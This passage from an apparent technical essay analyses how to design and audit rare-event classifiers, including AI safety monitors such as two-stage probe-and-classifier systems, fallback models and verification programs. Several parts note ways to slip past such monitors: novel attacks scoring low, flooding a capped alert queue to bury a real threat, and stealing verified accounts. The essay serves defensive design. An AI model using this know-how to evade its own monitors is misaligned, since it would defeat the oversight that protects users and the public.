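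Such records hold sensitive information about people who are mostly harmless, so keeping them intrudes on their privacy. The method also needs calibrated probabilities, and designers can seldom verify calibration for rare catastrophes. When few events are known, designers can use extreme-value thresholds instead, but these raise many false alarms.

### Auditing unflagged cases

Reviewers can audit a random sample of the unflagged cases to find events that better records would miss because nobody examined them. Designers weight each audited case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If reviewers examine one unflagged case in 90, each audited case counts as 90, and a single missed event in the sample suggests about 90 missed events among all unflagged cases. Flagged cases keep a weight of 1 because reviewers examine all of them. The weighted data represent the whole population, so they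 correct for selective labels in both training and testing.

Randomly auditing unflagged cases works well for common events. In the million-case example, however, the wide setting leaves only 2 real events among about 900,000 unflagged cases, so about 98 out of 100 random audits of 10,000 cases would find nothing. After a clean audit, we could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 270 events were missed, although the whole million contains just 100. At five minutes a case, the audit would take about as long as reviewing every flag at the narrow setting.

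Reviewers can improve their chances by sampling more heavily among high scores. Suppose they examine 9,000 of the 45,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases and 1,000 of the other 855,000. What they can expect to find depends on where the missed events are:

| Location of the 2 missed events | Events the audit expects to find |
|---|---|
| 80% chance that each is among the 45,000 highest scores | 0.32 |
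| Spread evenly over all the unflagged cases | 0.02 |
| Both outside the 45,000 highest scores | 0.002 |

Sampling by score therefore assumes that the classifier ranks the events it misses above most harmless cases. That is reasonable for events just below the threshold, but a new kind of attack may get a very low score, and this audit is then worse than a random one. Low-scoring cases still need some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for cases that are never sampled. The estimate is also unstable, because one event found among the low scores would count as 855 events.

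Another approach estimates the total number of events from the flagged cases alone. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on measuring rare failures, multiplies the share of cases above a threshold by the PPV there and divides by sensitivity. In the narrow setting, this gives 10,089 flags × 0.89% / 0.9, or 100 events. The method assumes that PPV and sensitivity are the same in the new population as in the labelled examples, but PPV depends on the base rate. If the number of real events halved to 50, the narrow setting would still raise about 10,045 flags, and the formula would still give about 100 events. *SCARCE* restricts the assumption to classifiers whose harmless cases score far below the threshold, which rules out the narrow setting because more than 99% of its flags are false.

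For very rare events, it may be better to choose audit cases with a second classifier that uses different evidence. CIOMS suggests running an independent model alongside the main one as a form of oversight. Cases that the first classifier cleared but the second flagged are a promising place to look for misses, although this method won't find events that both classifiers miss.

### A broad first stage and a precise second stage

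A second stage, as in Anthropic's classifiers, can recheck what the first stage flags, so a low first threshold doesn't have to mean that every false alarm goes to a person or blocks the user. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 object-detection program whose first layer quickly rejected most of an image using little compute.

Suppose the wide setting is the first stage, and the second stage flags 95% of the real events it receives and 0.1% of the harmless cases. It receives 98 real events and 99,990 harmless cases, and flags about 93 of the real events and 100 of the harmless cases. PPV rises from 0.1% to 48%, and the system still catches more events than the narrow setting does.

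*Agentic Security* (2026) expresses this gain in likelihood ratios, which multiply when the stages' errors are independent. The first stage has a ratio of 98% / 10%, or 9.8, and the second 95% / 0.1%, or 950. Together they multiply the odds of a real event by 9,310, which raises a base rate of one in 10,000 to nearly even odds.

The gain disappears quickly if the second stage repeats the first stage's mistakes:

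| Share of first-stage false alarms that the second stage automatically repeats | False alarms left | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 48% |
| 1% | 1,100 | 7.8% |
| 10% | 10,100 | 0.9% |
| All | 99,990 | 0.1% |

If the second stage repeats one in ten of the first stage's mistakes, PPV falls back to that of the narrow setting. Two versions of the same language model might easily repeat that many if both treat any mention of a virus as dangerous. *Agentic Security* recommends that the second stage come from a different provider, use a different kind of evidence, or check a property that the first-stage model cannot fake.

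Shared mistakes are common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested systems in which a cheap AI judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to another judge. When the cheap judge's most confident decisions were wrong, the other judge made the same error 80.5% to 92.8% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with a baseline of 33.6% to 63.7%. Sending those cases to the other judge would therefore rarely have helped.

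The second stage also cannot recover events that the first one drops. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a lightweight first stage for finding pop-ups and banners that cover web pages. Forwarding 62.6% of 2,364 pages kept only 79% of the real overlays, and keeping 95% required forwarding 88.6%. *WebOverlay* recommends running the better model on every page when a miss has serious consequences.

Even a sensitive first stage saves little work if its false alarm rate is high. In *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026), the first stage caught all 20 defects among 249 images but also forwarded 113 harmless images, so more than half of the images still went to the second stage. The classifier in *Automating the Expert Eye* (2026) did better, reducing 970 measurements from experiments that pull on molecules to 89 for human review while keeping 12 of the 13 rare events. With so few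 events, though, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%.

Anthropic's production system shows that two stages can keep both refusals and added computation low. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. The system added 3.5% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built. An intermediate two-stage version refused only 0.036% of traffic, but testers found serious weaknesses in it 74% more often. The final design accepted more refusals in exchange for fewer misses.

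Designers can also build the asymmetry into the rule for sending cases to further review. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a fast screen for cyberattacks and faults in water networks that may settle a case only by judging it benign. In a stricter version, a separate rule-based check must agree before the screen can dismiss a case, and a language model reviews everything else. This sends more cases to review, and it prevents the screen from dismissing a real attack only when the rule-based check doesn't miss the same attack.

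### More responses than block or allow

If blocking is the only response, the designer must choose between refusing many harmless requests and letting moderately suspicious ones through untouched. With a range of responses, the designer can act on slight suspicion with little disruption to harmless users.

Suppose that helping with a dangerous request does 100,000 units of harm on average. The system can respond in three ways, and Elkan's general formula gives the probability at which each one becomes the best choice:

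| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Share of the harm it prevents | Best from a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what the user needs | 1 | 30% | 1 in 30,000 |
| Pass to a less capable model | 5 | 80% | 1 in 12,500 |
| Block | 50 | 95% | 1 in 330 |

With blocking alone, the best threshold would be a probability of about 1 in 1,900. With the two milder responses added, users whose requests fall between 1 in 1,900 and 1 in 330 get an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. The system also applies a milder response to requests between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 1,900, which it would otherwise have ignored. Both groups are better served with the same cost ratio.

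The figures for prevented harm are the least reliable. Asking a clarifying question helps when an honest user can easily supply the missing context, but an attacker can invent a laboratory and a supervisor. Passing the request to a less capable model helps only if that model cannot give the dangerous answer. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 would give a malicious user much less help than Fable 5, so it sends blocked biology questions to Opus 5. It would have to repeat that assessment whenever it replaced the fallback model.

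Retraining on wrongly blocked topics cannot help a vaccine researcher whose questions look the same as an attacker's. The system needs information about the person as well as the text. Suppose a verification process accepts 95% of honest professionals and 2% of attackers who apply. Passing it then divides the odds that a user is dangerous by about 47, so a question that should be blocked when an unverified user asks it may fall well below the blocking threshold when a verified user does.

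Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, works this way for computer security. Anthropic's public models can review code and look for vulnerabilities in a user's own software, but classifiers may interrupt other work, such as analysing malware. Approved professionals get fewer blocks, in three tiers called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and promise to meet security requirements, and Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Anthropic also runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which loosens biology safeguards on some models.

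Verification means that fewer legitimate requests are blocked, but it subjects users to some surveillance and paperwork. The security program normally requires data retention and human review of automated flags, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier. Anthropic may turn down an organisation because of the country it operates in or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A student or independent researcher may therefore still be unable to get a legitimate question answered.

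Attackers also have an unusually strong reason to apply or to steal an approved member's account. The program's security rules address account theft and will require Defense members to use phishing-resistant logins by December 15, 2026. But the value of verification depends on how many attackers get through, which the program's page doesn't estimate.

### Letting the classifier abstain

Human review is another response, and conformal prediction is a way to decide which cases need it. A conformal classifier can output "harmless", "real", both labels or neither. The system acts on a single label and sends all other cases to a reviewer.

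The simplest version has four steps:

1. Set aside cases whose true labels are known and which the classifier did not train on.
2. For each one, calculate how badly the true label fits, as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave it.
3. Find a cutoff that about 90% of these numbers do not exceed.
4. For a new case, include every label whose number is at or below the cutoff.

If new cases come from the same population as the ones set aside, the answer will include the true label at least 90% of the time, even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated. This share is called coverage. But the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. When only 1% of cases are real events, the classifier can reach 90% by covering only harmless cases. The class-conditional version fixes this by calculating a separate cutoff for each class.

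*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compared these methods on 15 datasets with base rates from 0.17% to 30%. It used seven kinds of classifier and weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

| Method | Coverage of real events | Cases sent to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for all cases | 30.5% | 12.5% |
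| Separate cutoff for each class | 92.2% | 38.3% |
| Separate cutoffs with cost control | 97.7% | 71.9% |

On a dataset of truck failures, a single cutoff covered fewer than 1% of real failures with some models, while separate cutoffs covered 89.8%. This is strong evidence against using a single cutoff for rare events.

However, high coverage does not mean that the classifier recognised the events. The answer "both" always includes the true class, so a classifier that gave it every time would have 100% coverage and leave every case to reviewers. The cost-controlled method comes fairly close to doing this.

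Whether abstention saves money depends on what a review costs. Singh and colleagues report an average cost per case of 0.021 for the cost-controlled method and 0.340 for an ordinary cost-based threshold, in units of one false alarm. The 0.021 must exclude the cost of reviews, because reviewing 71.9% of cases at even 0.1 each would cost 0.072 per case. By these figures, abstention is worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 0.44 of a false alarm. In the text, they report a saving of 38.6% at a review cost of 0.5, but they put the cost of the same ordinary threshold at 0.510 instead of 0.340, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

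When reviewers are scarce, Singh and colleagues also propose lowering the coverage target until the number of reviews fits the budget, which allows more misses. If the target for real events falls from 90% to 80%, the system may wrongly clear up to 20 of every 100 real events instead of 10. The researchers warn that tired reviewers make more errors, which their cost model ignores, and that the cutoff becomes unreliable with few known events. With 30 events, the method can guarantee at most about 97% coverage unless it always includes "real", the same limit as a threshold set at the lowest known score. A guarantee of 99.9% requires 999 events.

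### Keeping reviewers accurate

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling the screeners afterwards. Other organisations can also add known cases to a review queue, to measure how often reviewers miss them and to let reviewers see realistic cases more often.

Measuring how often reviewers miss events takes few seeded cases. Real events make up 0.1% of flags at the wide setting. Adding about 910 seeded events would raise the combined share of real and seeded events to 1% and increase the work by less than 1%. If reviewers missed 10% of the seeded events, the organisation would know their miss rate to within about two percentage points.

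Countering the low-prevalence effect is harder. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' experiment still missed 30% of cancers when 1% of the mammograms showed one. Raising the share to 10% would take about 11,000 seeded events, or 11% more work. An occasional batch with many known threats would take less work, and the baggage screeners in the 2013 study stayed more accurate in the set that followed such a batch. Reviewers who say "yes" more readily will also confirm more harmless cases, so the organisation should seed known harmless cases too. It must remove all the seeded cases before anyone acts or trains on them, and replace them often enough that reviewers do not learn to recognise them.

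A second reviewer can remove most of the wrong positive labels with little extra work. In the wide setting, the original reviewers label 88 real events and 1,000 harmless cases as positive. If an equally able reviewer independently judges only those 1,088 cases, both will label about 79 real events and 10 harmless cases as positive. Wrong labels fall from 92% of the positives to 11%, and the second review takes about 90 hours. Because the reviewers disagree on about nine real events, agreement should be required for a training label but not for a protective response.

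The second reviewer should not see the classifier's score or the first verdict. CIOMS also prefers that people who label test data not know what the AI model decided, and it recommends having several people label at least part of the data. Blinding prevents anchoring, but it can't correct a misconception both reviewers share. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's wrong confirmations, 86% of the positive labels will still be wrong.

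Feedback can also help, as long as it covers both kinds of error. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, students ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether each one was valid. But Lyu and colleagues found that as real events grow rare, people who get feedback become stricter about what they count as real, so feedback on live flags alone could increase misses. Feedback on a batch of seeded cases with a substantial share of real events avoids much of this problem.

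### Capping the alerts

An organisation can also cap the number of alerts and show reviewers only the highest-scoring ones. With a cap of 10,000 at the wide setting, reviewers would still see about 89 of the 98 flagged events.

A cap leaves some flagged events unread, nine in this example, but overloaded reviewers would miss far more, and less predictably. This justifies a cap while the number of reviewers is fixed, but it doesn't justify having so few reviewers. Reading the remaining 90,000 flags would take about 7,500 hours, or 830 hours for each additional event. At $3 of reviewer time per flag, that is about $30,000 per event, before counting any harm to the people wrongly flagged. An organisation that believes a miss costs millions should hire enough reviewers to read the remaining flags.

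Attackers could also exploit a fixed cap by sending thousands of alarming but harmless messages to push a real threat down the list. Flags beyond the cap should get some automatic response, such as switching to a less capable model. A passive notice is not enough, since clinicians in Walsh and colleagues' trial chose to screen after only 4% of them. The record should list these cases as "flagged, unread", not as harmless.

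Removing repeated alerts about the same patient is safer than capping the total number of alerts. In Kline-Simon and colleagues' data, counting only first visits cut the daily alerts from 162 to 2. A hospital could suppress repeats for a few days unless the patient's score rises, which would save much of the work of reviewing alerts while still flagging patients who get worse.

### What a report on a rare-event classifier should disclose

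Outsiders can judge these choices only if the organisation publishes more than an accuracy figure. Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, offer a framework and checklist for people who buy or build such classifiers. They warn that test results look too good when the test set has an unrealistic share of real events or too few difficult ones. On a balanced test set, for example, the narrow setting would have a PPV of 98.9%, compared with 0.9% in use.

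The table applies their framework to the problems of a low threshold:

| Part of the framework | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|
| Problem framing | What counts as a real event, what follows a flag, and the cost ratio |
| Test set design | How the testers found the real events, how many there were, and how many were difficult |
| Statistics suited to the base rate | Sensitivity, false alarm rate and PPV at the threshold in use, with their uncertainty, and the base rates in the test and in use |
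| Robustness | Results for different groups, languages and periods, and for deliberate disguises |
| Human workflow | The share of flags that people read and act on, reviewers' errors on seeded cases, and any cap |
| Examination of individual cases | Typical and surprising examples of catches, misses and false alarms |

CIOMS explains that testers often use search rules to find enough real examples of a rare event. Those rules tend to find the obvious ones, so the measured sensitivity is too high. To measure PPV, testers can run the classifier on a random sample of real traffic and label everything it flags, but labeling only the flagged cases doesn't reveal the events the classifier missed. The report should therefore describe any audit of unflagged cases separately, including how reviewers chose them and how many they examined.

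Norén and colleagues add a review of individual cases because two classifiers with the same score can make very different mistakes. CIOMS gives the example of software that removes names from medical reports. Failing to remove a full name after "Mr" is a glaring error, but even an expert may be unable to tell whether "AF" is a person's initials or short for atrial fibrillation.

A company defending against attackers has reason not to publish the cases its classifier missed, because they show how to get past it. The company can still publish how many it found and how it looked for them, and let independent experts inspect the examples confidentially.
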